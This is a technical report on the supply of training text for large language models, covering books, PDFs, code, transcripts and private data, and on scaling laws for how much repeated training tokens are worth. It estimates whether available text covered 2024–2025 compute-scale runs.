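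Anthropic, which didn't have Google's scans, pirated over seven million copies of books, according to the *Order on Fair Use* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order was issued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that three authors brought over the training of Claude. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) lists more than 196,000 copies from a collection called Books3 and at least 5 million from Library Genesis. The rest, up to about 2 million, came from the Pirate Library Mirror. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* dates the downloads to 2021 and 2022.

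Anthropic also bought used print books in bulk and scanned them. Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* gives their number only as "millions". Each million would add about 0.11 trillion tokens if none were already in the pirated collection, but IPWatchdog (2025) reports that some were. The seven million pirated copies may also include duplicates, because the same title can appear in more than one pirate library. For each model, Anthropic trained on a selection of the books it held, not all of them.

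Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Any developer willing to take the legal risk could therefore have used the 3.5 trillion tokens in the shadow libraries, while a more careful one would have had much less. *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (Willison, 2024) reports that Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text from the French lab PleIAs, contains 0.93 trillion tokens of public-domain books, newspapers and similar texts. That is slightly more than Anthropic's seven million books would contain at the average length of an e-book, although much of it is presumably old.

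### Papers and other documents

PDFs make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl's files, and the usual web corpora exclude them. Text is hard to extract from a PDF because the file records where to draw each letter and may not mark paragraphs. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a large-scale extraction that produced more than 3 trillion tokens. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025) reports 475 million documents, so the average is about 6,300 tokens per document.

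Common Crawl used to cut off any file at one megabyte, which left about a quarter of PDFs incomplete in one 2023 crawl. Hugging Face therefore tried to download 303 million files again and got 162 million, because many of the links were dead. Together with the files that were already complete, these made 1.29 billion distinct PDFs. Removing exact copies reduced the 583 million English documents to 364 million, removing spam reduced them to 313 million, and removing near-copies left 207 million.

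Hugging Face searched for near-copies across the whole collection in each language, so the 3 trillion tokens are close to a count of unique text. The comparable figure for web pages in Common Crawl is 10 to 18 trillion tokens in all languages. PDFs, a fraction of a percent of the files, therefore add between a sixth and a third to the text. Some reports exist both as a PDF and as a web page, which would make the real addition a bit smaller. Some of the text may also be of little use, since one of the largest English sources is a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.

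FinePDFs came out in 2025, but a large developer could have done the same work a year earlier. The most expensive part is reading scanned pages with a vision model, which Hugging Face did for 369 million documents at about 5 pages a second per H100. At 10 pages per document, that takes about 200,000 H100-hours, or $400,000 at $2 an hour. Even if scanned documents are several times longer, the cost is small next to a training run of $200 million or more.

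Academic papers overlap heavily with this collection. Educating Silicon estimates that researchers have published about 180 million papers of 4,500 words each, or 1 trillion tokens. Shadow libraries hold around 100 million of these, or 0.56 trillion tokens, and many of the rest are behind paywalls. A developer using only openly licensed material could have taken 0.22 trillion tokens of academic text and 0.39 trillion of government, financial and legal documents from Common Corpus.

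American federal court filings are public but hard to get. Pacer, the courts' electronic record system, held over a billion documents in 2014, averaging 9 pages each. Educating Silicon puts the total by 2024 at more than 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens. Pacer charges 10 cents a page, so the whole archive would cost about a billion dollars, and a lot of it is standard legal wording.

### Speech

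The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video to train GPT-4. At 140 words a minute, an hour of speech has 8,400 words, or 10,500 tokens:

1,000,000 hours × 10,500 tokens per hour ≈ 10.5 billion tokens

The transcripts come to about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the data for an 18-trillion-token run. They may have given GPT-4 more natural conversation to learn from, but they barely increased the amount of text.

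YouTube had about 14.7 billion public videos in 2024, averaging 615 seconds each, or 2.5 billion hours in all. Educating Silicon guesses that a quarter of this contains useful speech, which gives 630 million hours and 6.6 trillion tokens. TikTok might hold another 4.6 trillion tokens, though that estimate is rougher. All the world's podcasts, about 100 million episodes of 40 minutes, contain only 0.7 trillion.

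Google owns YouTube and could transcribe its videos freely. Any other developer would have to download them first, against the wishes of Google, a competitor. For such a developer, 100 million hours seems a generous upper limit. That is 100 times what OpenAI reportedly transcribed, and would yield about 1 trillion tokens. Few of the transcripts would already be in a web crawl, apart from those that podcasters and broadcasters publish themselves.

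### Private text

The largest stocks of all are private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps hold over 1,000 trillion tokens and that people send about 625 trillion tokens of distinct email a year. They put closed platforms such as Facebook at around 1,000 trillion as well. These figures are good only to an order of magnitude. (The messaging sum turns 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when it should be about 7, but an error of that size makes little difference here.)

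Short messages and social media posts don't belong in the supply, because the people who wrote them did not expect anyone to train on them and they are probably much poorer material than web pages. Meta has the most to gain from using such text, since Facebook posts and comments alone may amount to 100 trillion tokens, but according to Educating Silicon it reportedly used no user data for Llama 3.

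### Low and high totals

The low column counts text that a cautious developer, or one with little time to collect it, could have had. The high column counts text that a determined developer could have had if it was willing to use pirate libraries but had no special access to another company's data. The last column includes text that hardly anyone could get, but excludes private messages, email and social media posts. All entries are in trillions of unique tokens.

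| Source | Low | High | Existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.8 | 4.9 | 20 |
| Books | 0.8 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Papers, PDFs and official documents | 0.6 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Transcribed speech | 0.01 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 2.2 | 13 | about 60 |

The high figure for documents is a little too high because it adds the papers in shadow libraries to FinePDFs without subtracting those that appear in both. Google, with its own book scans and all of YouTube, could reach a total of about 25 trillion tokens.

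These sources matter more to a developer with less web text. Even the low total adds 44% to the low web figure of 5 trillion tokens. The high total adds about the same proportion to the middle web figure of 30 trillion, but only 13% to the high figure of 100 trillion. Code and PDFs account for about 60% of the high total. Anthropic's seven million pirated copies of books add less than a trillion tokens, though books get most of the attention in court.

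The gain in quality is harder to measure. Hugging Face trained small models, with 1.67 billion parameters, on 36 billion tokens each. Models trained on a mix of PDFs and good web pages did better than models trained on only the web pages or on the newer version of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. PDFs are also longer, which makes them useful for teaching a model to follow a long document. The longest 5% of PDFs have at least 68,000 characters, while the same cutoff in the web corpora is 11,000 to 13,000.

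Curated text is not always better, though, as the RefinedWeb result showed. Villalobos and colleagues cite another 2023 experiment, on The Pile, in which raising the share of web text to between 40 and 70% improved the results substantially. They also cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which adding code helped make up for a shortage of ordinary text, even when up to three quarters of it was missing. Code, books, papers and transcripts were a large part of the supply for a developer that relied on deduplicated English pages from Common Crawl, but they probably improved the mix more than they enlarged it for one with a good private crawl.

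## How much is a repeated token worth?

A developer who has 5 trillion unique tokens but needs 18 trillion for a training run can train on the same text several times. In the largest published test, four passes over a dataset were almost as good as one pass over a dataset four times the size. But that test used about 10^22 FLOP, and several newer scaling laws imply that larger models benefit less from repetition. Near 10^26 FLOP, four passes over U unique tokens are probably worth between 2U and 3.7U fresh tokens.

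### The four-epoch result

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. In the main comparison, they kept model size and total training tokens the same at each compute budget and varied only the amount of unique text. The largest models in that comparison had 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 178 billion tokens, counting repeats, from C4, a filtered web corpus. At that size, four epochs over 44 billion unique tokens gave a loss only 0.5% higher than one epoch over 178 billion unique tokens.

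Test scores showed the same pattern. The team trained five 2.8-billion-parameter models at each level of repetition and averaged their results on 19 tasks, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. The average was 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after 14 and 14.1 after 44. The difference between one epoch and four is within the noise.

### The decay formula

The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to these runs assumes that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Call that fraction δ, and let R be the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The effective tokens, D', are then

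D' = U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + ... + (1 − δ)^R]

With R* = (1 − δ)/δ, this sum is close to

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D' takes the place of D in the Chinchilla loss formula. The fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.39, so each repeat loses about 6% of its value. For four epochs, R = 3:

- 3/15.39 = 0.195
- 1 − e^(−0.195) = 0.177
- 15.39 × 0.177 = 2.73
- D' = U + 2.73U = 3.73U

The three repeated passes do the work of 2.73 fresh ones, so a repeated token is worth 91% of a fresh one on average.

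Sixteen epochs over U unique tokens are worth 10.6U fresh tokens, and by then another epoch adds less than 40% as much as the same amount of fresh text would. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4U.

R* is hard to pin down, but four epochs come out nearly the same whatever its value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, refitted the formula to the C4 runs and also fitted it to their own. Some of their runs used much stronger weight decay than usual. (Weight decay is a setting that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its text.)

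| Runs | R* | Four epochs | Eight epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, as published | 15.4 | 3.7U | 6.6U | 16.4U |
| C4, refitted by Lovelace and colleagues | 23.8 | 3.8U | 7.1U | 24.8U |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5U | 5.6U | 8.8U |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7U | 6.5U | 15.0U |

The published fit also assumes that parameters lose value when a model is too large for its dataset. A version in which only repeated tokens lose value fits the same runs slightly worse and gives R* = 2.9, which makes four epochs worth 2.9U.

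### When more repetition does harm

In the decay formula, extra epochs can become worthless, but they never make the model worse. Repetition can make real models overfit, meaning they start to memorise the training text and get worse at predicting new text. In the 44-epoch runs on C4, the loss began to rise partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit, reasoning that a developer can stop early or use a smaller model.

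In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. At each model size, they also trained models for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text. They could then measure the value of repeats by looking up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run, without relying on a fitted formula.

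Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh ones. Over more epochs the average value of a repeat fell, and it reached one half at roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

This is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. If a repeated token is still worth a little over half a fresh one at four epochs, the four epochs together are worth a little over (1 + 3 × 0.5)U = 2.5U, which is clearly less than 3.7U. Some of the gap may come from training settings, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

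Repetition works less well for code than for web text. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, 12 epochs over web text still beat one epoch at every model size, but 12 epochs over code were worse than one. A developer with only 0.8 trillion tokens of code therefore can't count on repeating it as often as its web pages. Order also matters, since repeating each chunk several times in a row was far worse than returning to it once per epoch.

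### A separate cost for repetition

Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 epochs for models of up to 500 million parameters. The decay formula explained only 58% of the variation in loss among their repeated runs at standard weight decay. They proposed a different one, whose simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

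This formula counts repeated tokens in full towards D but adds a separate penalty for repetition, which grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. Like the decay formula, it has one new constant, here called P, and it explained 95% of the variation. Chai and Xiong found nearly the same pattern in their own runs, with a penalty that rises as the 1.07th power of R × N/U.

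P depends on the training setup. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times the standard strength cut P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. The stronger setting gave a worse loss when models trained on the data only once, so it helps only when text is scarce.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each combination of model size and token count. For a 257-million-parameter model with 100 million unique tokens, strong weight decay lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42.

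They then added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token with some earlier tokens hidden at random. Xu and colleagues estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text, though it required extra computation. Their scaling law has no term for the number of epochs, so it can't be used to estimate the value of training for four epochs. It shows that extra unique text helps a large model more than a small one.

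Models trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one can tolerate far more repetition. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that such a model with 10 billion parameters could train for about 1,100 epochs on a trillion tokens before its loss rose. Xu and colleagues found that the two kinds of model had comparable losses once both used strong weight decay, so next-word models may have seemed less tolerant of repetition partly because earlier comparisons used too little weight decay.

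### More epochs or more parameters?

A developer who gets more compute but has a fixed dataset can train for more epochs or train a bigger model. Published advice conflicts on which to choose.

When unique data is limited, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend putting more of any extra compute into epochs than into parameters. In their fit, excess parameters lose value about three times as fast as repeated tokens. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a 6.3-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 epochs did better than an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for about seven.

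Lovelace and colleagues recommend the opposite once compute is plentiful. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, they trained the model that each law recommended and compared perplexity, the exponential of the loss:

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as fresh | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.3 |
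| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the first step of the 2023 analysis. Muennighoff and colleagues took the basic constants of the loss formula (E, A, B, α and β) from DeepMind's C4 data, not from their own runs. With those constants, the formula explains only 71% of the variation among their own single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition. Constants fitted to those runs explain 99%. When Lovelace and colleagues redid the analysis with the better constants, the fit no longer showed excess parameters losing value, and the recommendation reversed.

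The refit is convincing about the formula, but it doesn't account for the smaller model's win in the direct comparison. That comparison was a single pair of runs, at standard settings and a much larger scale than anything Lovelace and colleagues tried.

The two teams also studied different ratios of compute to text. Chai and Xiong's fit suggests that model size and epochs should at first grow together, at 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter. In the range they studied, the loss stopped improving at five or six epochs. They expect any further gains to come from much larger models with fewer than five training tokens per parameter, which is roughly where Lovelace and colleagues' advice applies.

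A 10^26 FLOP run with four epochs at about 20 tokens per parameter falls before that turning point. Chai and Xiong also found that, up to that point, developers lost almost nothing by ignoring the effect of repetition when choosing the model size. The dispute matters very little when planning a run of four epochs, though it matters a lot at 20.

### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Larger models tolerate less repetition when the dataset stays the same size. With 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs and their 2-billion-parameter model after about 4. When they gave each model unique text in proportion to its size, the best number of epochs hardly changed between 23 million and 1.2 billion parameters.

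The proportional case is more relevant here, because a bigger run would normally use more text too. At 10^26 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a four-epoch run would have 0.91 trillion parameters and 4.6 trillion unique tokens, or about five unique tokens per parameter. The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on C4 had the same ratio.

Unfortunately, an equal ratio doesn't guarantee an equal value. Fresh text lowers the loss by less and less as datasets grow. If the cost of repetition depends only on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, it stays the same while the benefit it offsets keeps shrinking. This can be worked through with the largest C4 run:

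1. The loss of that model was about 2.3, by the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, so a 0.5% rise is about 0.012.
2. By the same constants, the text penalty for 178 billion fresh tokens is 0.24. Adding 0.012 to it is like losing about 12% of the tokens, so four epochs were worth about 3.5U.
3. At 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data gives a text penalty of only 0.029 for 18.3 trillion fresh tokens. Adding 0.012 makes it 0.041.
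4. A text penalty of 0.041 corresponds to about 7.2 trillion fresh tokens, or 1.6U.

So the same four epochs would be worth 3.5U to a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 1.6U to one with 910 billion. The decay formula gives 3.7U for both, because in that formula the harm from repetition shrinks in proportion to the text penalty.

Chai and Xiong provide some evidence on which assumption is right. They trained models on a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, drawing half of those tokens from a subset repeated eight times. As the models grew from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the harm from repetition fell by a third on web text and by a fifth on code. The text penalty in Epoch AI's refit falls by about 70% over the same range, so the measured harm shrank more slowly than the refit implies. Even that decline may not continue, because Chai and Xiong attribute it to the shrinking share of parameters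 used for embeddings, which represent individual tokens, and that share is already small at 1.2 billion parameters.

However, the formula they fitted to their small models predicts a penalty for repeating data of about 0.03 for the largest C4 run, more than twice what Muennighoff and colleagues measured. The difference in weight decay could explain this, or the penalty could be smaller in bigger models.

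Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the decay formula but let R* vary. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and found

R* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

where the natural logarithm of K is 10.93. At five unique tokens per parameter, R* is about 7 for a 600-million-parameter model, and four epochs are worth about 3.5U. For a model with 0.91 trillion parameters, R* would be only 0.35. Even endless repetition would then be worth just 1.35U. Qin and colleagues themselves recommend four epochs only for models of around 3 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, and fewer for larger ones.

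This law is a shaky basis for such a long extrapolation. Its typical error on repeated runs is about 3.5% of the loss, seven times the whole effect of four epochs in the largest C4 run. For a model of that size, it gives 2.7U, compared with the 3.5U calculated above. Chai and Xiong also note that inferring a repeat's value from a fitted law magnifies small errors in the loss. Their direct measurements showed repeats becoming more valuable as training tokens per parameter rose, but this trend disappeared when they inferred the values from a fitted law on their own runs.

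The table compares the laws at five unique tokens per parameter. For the two rows from Lovelace and colleagues, the last column adds their penalty for repetition to the text penalty in Epoch AI's refit.

| Law | Largest repeated-data model in the fit | Four epochs at that size | Four epochs at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 3.7U | 3.7U |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 0.5 billion | 3.8U | 2.8U |
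| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 0.5 billion | 3.5U | 1.4U |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 3.5U | 1.4U |

Chai and Xiong's formula would penalize repetition even more, making four epochs worse than one at 10^26 FLOP. A more flexible version of Lovelace and colleagues' law fits their own runs best, but it predicts about three times the repetition penalty that Muennighoff and colleagues measured in the largest C4 run.

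The laws nearly agree within the range of the experiments but differ by more than a factor of two at 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating over a thousandfold or more in model size can't show which is right. Still, in most of the newer laws that allow the value of repetition to change with scale, it falls as scale increases, so 3.7U is better treated as an upper estimate than a central one.

### Repeating the best text or admitting worse text

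A developer who filters strictly gets better text but has to repeat it more often. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by ranking C4 documents with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. They kept the 25% with the lowest perplexity, which is the text the model predicted best. That left 44 billion tokens, which they went through almost twice in a training run of 84 billion tokens.

A 4.2-billion-parameter model trained on this selection averaged 25.3 on the 19 tasks, compared with 22.2 for models trained on one pass through unfiltered C4. Training on the best half, which needed no repetition, gave 24.7. The strict filter made almost no difference for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. On OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, the strict filter raised the larger model's score from 21.4 to 23.3.

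Two passes over good text can therefore beat one pass over mixed text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for German, which has much less text to choose from. Models trained repeatedly on a small selection of dense, informative documents kept outperforming models trained on new random documents, even well past four epochs.

The advantage disappears when the filtered set is too small for the run. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* compared DCLM-baseline with the larger RefinedWeb collection from which it was strictly filtered. Repeating DCLM-baseline worked well for small models trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. But when it had fewer unique tokens than the Chinchilla optimum, repeating it could be worse than training on the larger collection once.

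Jha and colleagues mixed DCLM-baseline with unfiltered web text in different proportions. In their setting, one pass over unfiltered text beat many passes over strictly filtered text. They think a moderate filter with some repetition is probably better than either.

More compute seems to favour looser filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), filtered text gave lower losses at small budgets, but the unfiltered pool did better at large ones. The crossover came earlier for larger models.

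Suppose a run needs 18 trillion tokens and the pool holds 30 trillion. Keeping the best tenth leaves 3 trillion tokens, which the developer would have to train on six times. Under the decay formula, that is worth 15.8 trillion fresh tokens. If repeats are worth half a fresh token on average, it is worth only 10.5 trillion. The selected text would have to be good enough to make up for losing 12% to 42% of the effective tokens. That is possible, but keeping half the pool avoids most of the risk. With a pool of 5 trillion, the best tenth would need 36 epochs, which no result here supports for a compute-optimal run.

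Adding code can also stretch a dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues could replace up to half of the ordinary text with Python without hurting scores on language tasks, but beyond that the scores fell quickly. They suggest doubling a dataset with code and then training for four epochs, which would give eight times as many training tokens. At 10^26 FLOP, the supply of code limits this approach, because a developer had at most 5 trillion tokens of it.

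### Rewording the text

A developer can have another model rewrite a document instead of training on the same text again. The facts stay much the same but the wording changes, which should make the text harder to memorise.

Qin and colleagues cite two studies of training on rephrased text. Maini and colleagues found in 2024 that rephrasing web documents made training about three times as fast. In 2025, Kang and colleagues reported speed-ups of five to ten times from a mix with about 30% rephrased text. These speed-ups are reductions in the training needed to reach a given result, so they don't mean that rephrasing multiplies a fixed stock of text by the same amount.

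Qin and colleagues compared rewording documents with repeating them. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote up to 16 versions of each document, in formats such as questions, tables and lists of frequently asked questions. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, rewording was clearly better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse for those above about 190 million. Extrapolating, they expect rewording to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

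A stronger rewriter might do better, partly because it could add information it had learned from other text. But for a very large model, this evidence doesn't justify a higher multiplier for reworded text than for repeated text.

### Two multipliers for four epochs

The generous multiplier is 3.7, the value from the decay formula. The largest C4 run comes close, at about 3.5. The 3.7 multiplier would hold at 10^26 FLOP if the harm from repetition kept shrinking as fast as the benefit of fresh text.

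The cautious multiplier is 2, which makes each repeated token worth a third of a fresh one. It is set below the 2.5U that Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest for small models without weight decay, to allow for a further decline with size. It is set above the 1.4U to 1.6U from extrapolating at standard weight decay, because those extrapolations go far beyond the measurements and a developer short of text could use stronger weight decay. The value of 2 is a judgement, and the true value could be lower.

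Both multipliers apply only to unique tokens, counted after near-copies are removed, so they should not be applied to a corpus like the 20-trillion-token version of FineWeb, which already repeats much of its text. The more cautious multiplier is the better choice for sparse models, since Jha and colleagues found that repetition starts to hurt sparse models sooner than dense ones.

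## Would the text have covered the runs of 2024 and 2025?

A developer with a large private crawl probably had enough text. It could have trained a dense model with 10^26 FLOP on fresh text alone, and a sparse one with little loss of efficiency. A developer limited to English pages from Common Crawl, with near-copies removed, would have had too little fresh text at every compute budget. For a sparse model, even four passes over that text would not have been enough.

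These answers depend on the total supply of unique tokens, which adds code, books, papers and transcripts to the web text. The low supply is 7.2 trillion tokens (5 trillion from the web and 2.2 trillion from the other sources), and the high supply is 113 trillion (100 trillion and 13 trillion). The middle supply is 35 trillion, with 30 trillion from the web and 5 trillion from the other sources. That 5 trillion is about halfway between 2.2 trillion and 13 trillion on a logarithmic scale.

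### Unique tokens for each run

For dense models, r = 20 is the rule of thumb, and r = 45 represents the law Meta reported for Llama 3. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* calculates that this law's ratio reaches 48 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For sparse models, Nesov gives r = 120 when the model uses one expert in 8 and r = 240 when it uses one in 32.

The last of these is the least likely. Most of the sparse scaling laws point to 30 to 45 trillion tokens at 10^26 FLOP, or about 54 to 120 tokens per active parameter. The evidence that sparsity raises this ratio is stronger than the evidence for how much it does. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) shows that in the optima Ludziejewski and colleagues reported, tokens per active parameter rise with the number of experts at every budget. But a developer may not want the sparsest design, because Abnar and colleagues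 found that among models with the same perplexity, sparser ones did worse on some types of task.

The unique tokens a run needs are its training tokens D divided by the value of the passes. For a sparse run with r = 120 at 10^26 FLOP:

- One pass: √(120 × 10^26/6) = 44.7 trillion
- Four passes worth 2: 44.7/2 = 22 trillion
- Four passes worth 3.7 (3.73 before rounding): 44.7/3.73 = 12 trillion

| Training compute (FLOP) | r | One pass | Four passes worth 2 | Four passes worth 3.7 | Low supply (7.2) | Middle supply (35) |
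|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 20 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 | Four passes, at 3.7 only | One pass |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 45 | 22 | 11 | 5.9 | Four passes, at 3.7 only | One pass |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 120 | 36 | 18 | 9.6 | Short by 25% | Four passes |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | 240 | 51 | 25 | 14 | Short by 47% | Four passes |
| 10^26 | 20 | 18.3 | 9.1 | 4.9 | Four passes, at 3.7 only | One pass |
| 10^26 | 45 | 27 | 14 | 7.3 | Short by 2% | One pass |
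| 10^26 | 120 | 45 | 22 | 12 | Short by 40% | Four passes |
| 10^26 | 240 | 63 | 32 | 17 | Short by 58% | Four passes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 20 | 25.8 | 13 | 6.9 | Four passes, at 3.7 only | One pass |
| 2 × 10^26 | 45 | 39 | 19 | 10 | Short by 31% | Four passes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 120 | 63 | 32 | 17 | Short by 58% | Four passes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 240 | 89 | 45 | 24 | Short by 70% | Four passes, at 3.7 only |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | 20 | 39 | 20 | 10.5 | Short by 31% | Four passes |
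| 4.6 × 10^26 | 45 | 59 | 29 | 16 | Short by 54% | Four passes |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | 120 | 96 | 48 | 26 | Short by 72% | Four passes, at 3.7 only |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | 240 | 136 | 68 | 36 | Short by 80% | Short by 4% |

Token counts are in trillions. The last two columns give the fewest passes needed or, where four passes aren't enough, the share of the required text still missing when four passes are generously counted as 3.7 times the supply. The high supply has no column because one pass covers every case except the last, where its 113 trillion tokens fall 17% short of the 136 trillion needed.

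With the middle supply, a dense run needs no repeated text up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP under the rule of thumb, and even at Grok 3's budget it needs only 12% more text than the supply. The low supply is enough only for dense runs, and only if repeated text is nearly as useful as new text.

### What a shortfall costs

The four-pass columns don't count the extra compute that repetition uses. If four passes are worth 3.73, the run processes 7% more tokens than it benefits from. If they are worth 2, it processes twice as many, and a developer with a fixed compute budget has to halve the model's size to process them.

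Suppose a dense run at 10^26 FLOP has a quarter of the text it needs, or 4.6 trillion unique tokens. With the exponents from Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data, the options compare like this:

| Use of the compute | Equivalent loss of compute |
|---|---|
| Four passes worth 3.7, optimal model size | 7% |
| Four passes worth 2, optimal model size | 52% |
| One pass, model four times as large | 49% |

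So if repeats are worth as little as the cautious multiplier implies, training on the text several times is no better than training a bigger model on it once. In that case, "four passes" in the table is a poor description of what the developer should do.

A single pass through the text is a useful worst case because it doesn't depend on the value of repeated text. With the middle supply and 10^26 FLOP, a sparse run that reads its text once loses about 2% of its compute at r = 120 and 12% at r = 240, if the same exponents apply. A dense run with the low supply loses about 26%. Such losses matter when a training run costs several hundred million dollars, but they would not have stopped anyone from training.

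With the low supply, a sparse run at r = 120 loses about 15% of its compute if four passes are worth 3.7, and about 60% if they are worth 2. Both losses are relative to a sparse model with plenty of text, not a dense model.

### The largest run a dataset supports

Solving D = √(rC/6) for compute gives the largest run for which a dataset is big enough to be compute-optimal:

C = 6D²/r

The largest datasets with a published size in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens. If all of them were unique:

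- One pass, r = 20: 6 × (1.5 × 10^13)²/20 = 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- Four passes worth 3.73, r = 20: 6 × (5.6 × 10^13)²/20 = 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP
- Four passes worth 3.73, r = 120: 6 × (5.6 × 10^13)²/120 = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The same dataset is therefore just enough for a run at Epoch AI's benchmark-based compute figure for GPT-4.5, or enough for one with twice Grok 3's compute, depending on how many times the developer can repeat the data. A sparse architecture removes most of the gain from repetition.

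| Unique tokens (trillions) | One pass, r = 20 | Four passes worth 3.7, r = 20 | One pass, r = 120 | Four passes worth 3.7, r = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (low) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 15 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 35 (middle) | 3.7 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^27 | 6.1 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^26 |
| 113 (high) | 3.8 × 10^27 | 5.3 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 8.9 × 10^27 |

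The entries are in FLOP. Past these sizes, a developer can still improve the model by adding parameters. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this "undertraining" can add the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. The exponents from the refit give a similar limit of about 56 times, which only an infinitely large model would reach.

### Why the exact compute matters least

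The number of tokens needed varies by a factor of 2.7 across the four budgets. Raising r from 20 to 240 multiplies it by 3.5. Estimates of the text supply differ by a factor of 16. If GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10^26 FLOP rather than 10^26, it would need 41% more tokens, a smaller difference than that between a dense and a sparse design.

The compute for an optimal run grows with the square of the number of tokens, so duplicates greatly affect how large a run the text can support. If every token is counted, FineWeb's 20 trillion support a dense, single-pass run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Removing near-copies across all crawls leaves 4 trillion tokens, which support only 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a 25th as much.

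Filtering for quality also shrinks the largest possible single-pass run. Keeping only the best tenth of a 35-trillion-token pool cuts it by a factor of 100, from 3.7 × 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula treats all tokens as equal, so a strict filter may still be worth it. But a developer that used only the best pages could have been short of text even though plenty remained on the web.

Architecture matters less than the supply of text, but only a model's developers know its architecture precisely. Moving from r = 20 to r = 120 divides the supported compute by six. With 15 trillion unique tokens and a generous four passes over them, the text would cover every 2024 and 2025 run in the table at r = 20, but would fall short of a 2 × 10^26 FLOP run at r = 120.

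### Repetition may change the best ratio

All of this assumes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same when text repeats. It probably doesn't, and researchers disagree about whether it rises or falls.

*Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* infers from the small-scale charts of Muennighoff and colleagues that the optimum is about 30 tokens per parameter at 20 repetitions and 40 at 60 repetitions. It treats this as weak evidence that heavy repetition could double or triple the optimal ratio at larger scales. Doubling the ratio would raise every token count in the table by 41%.

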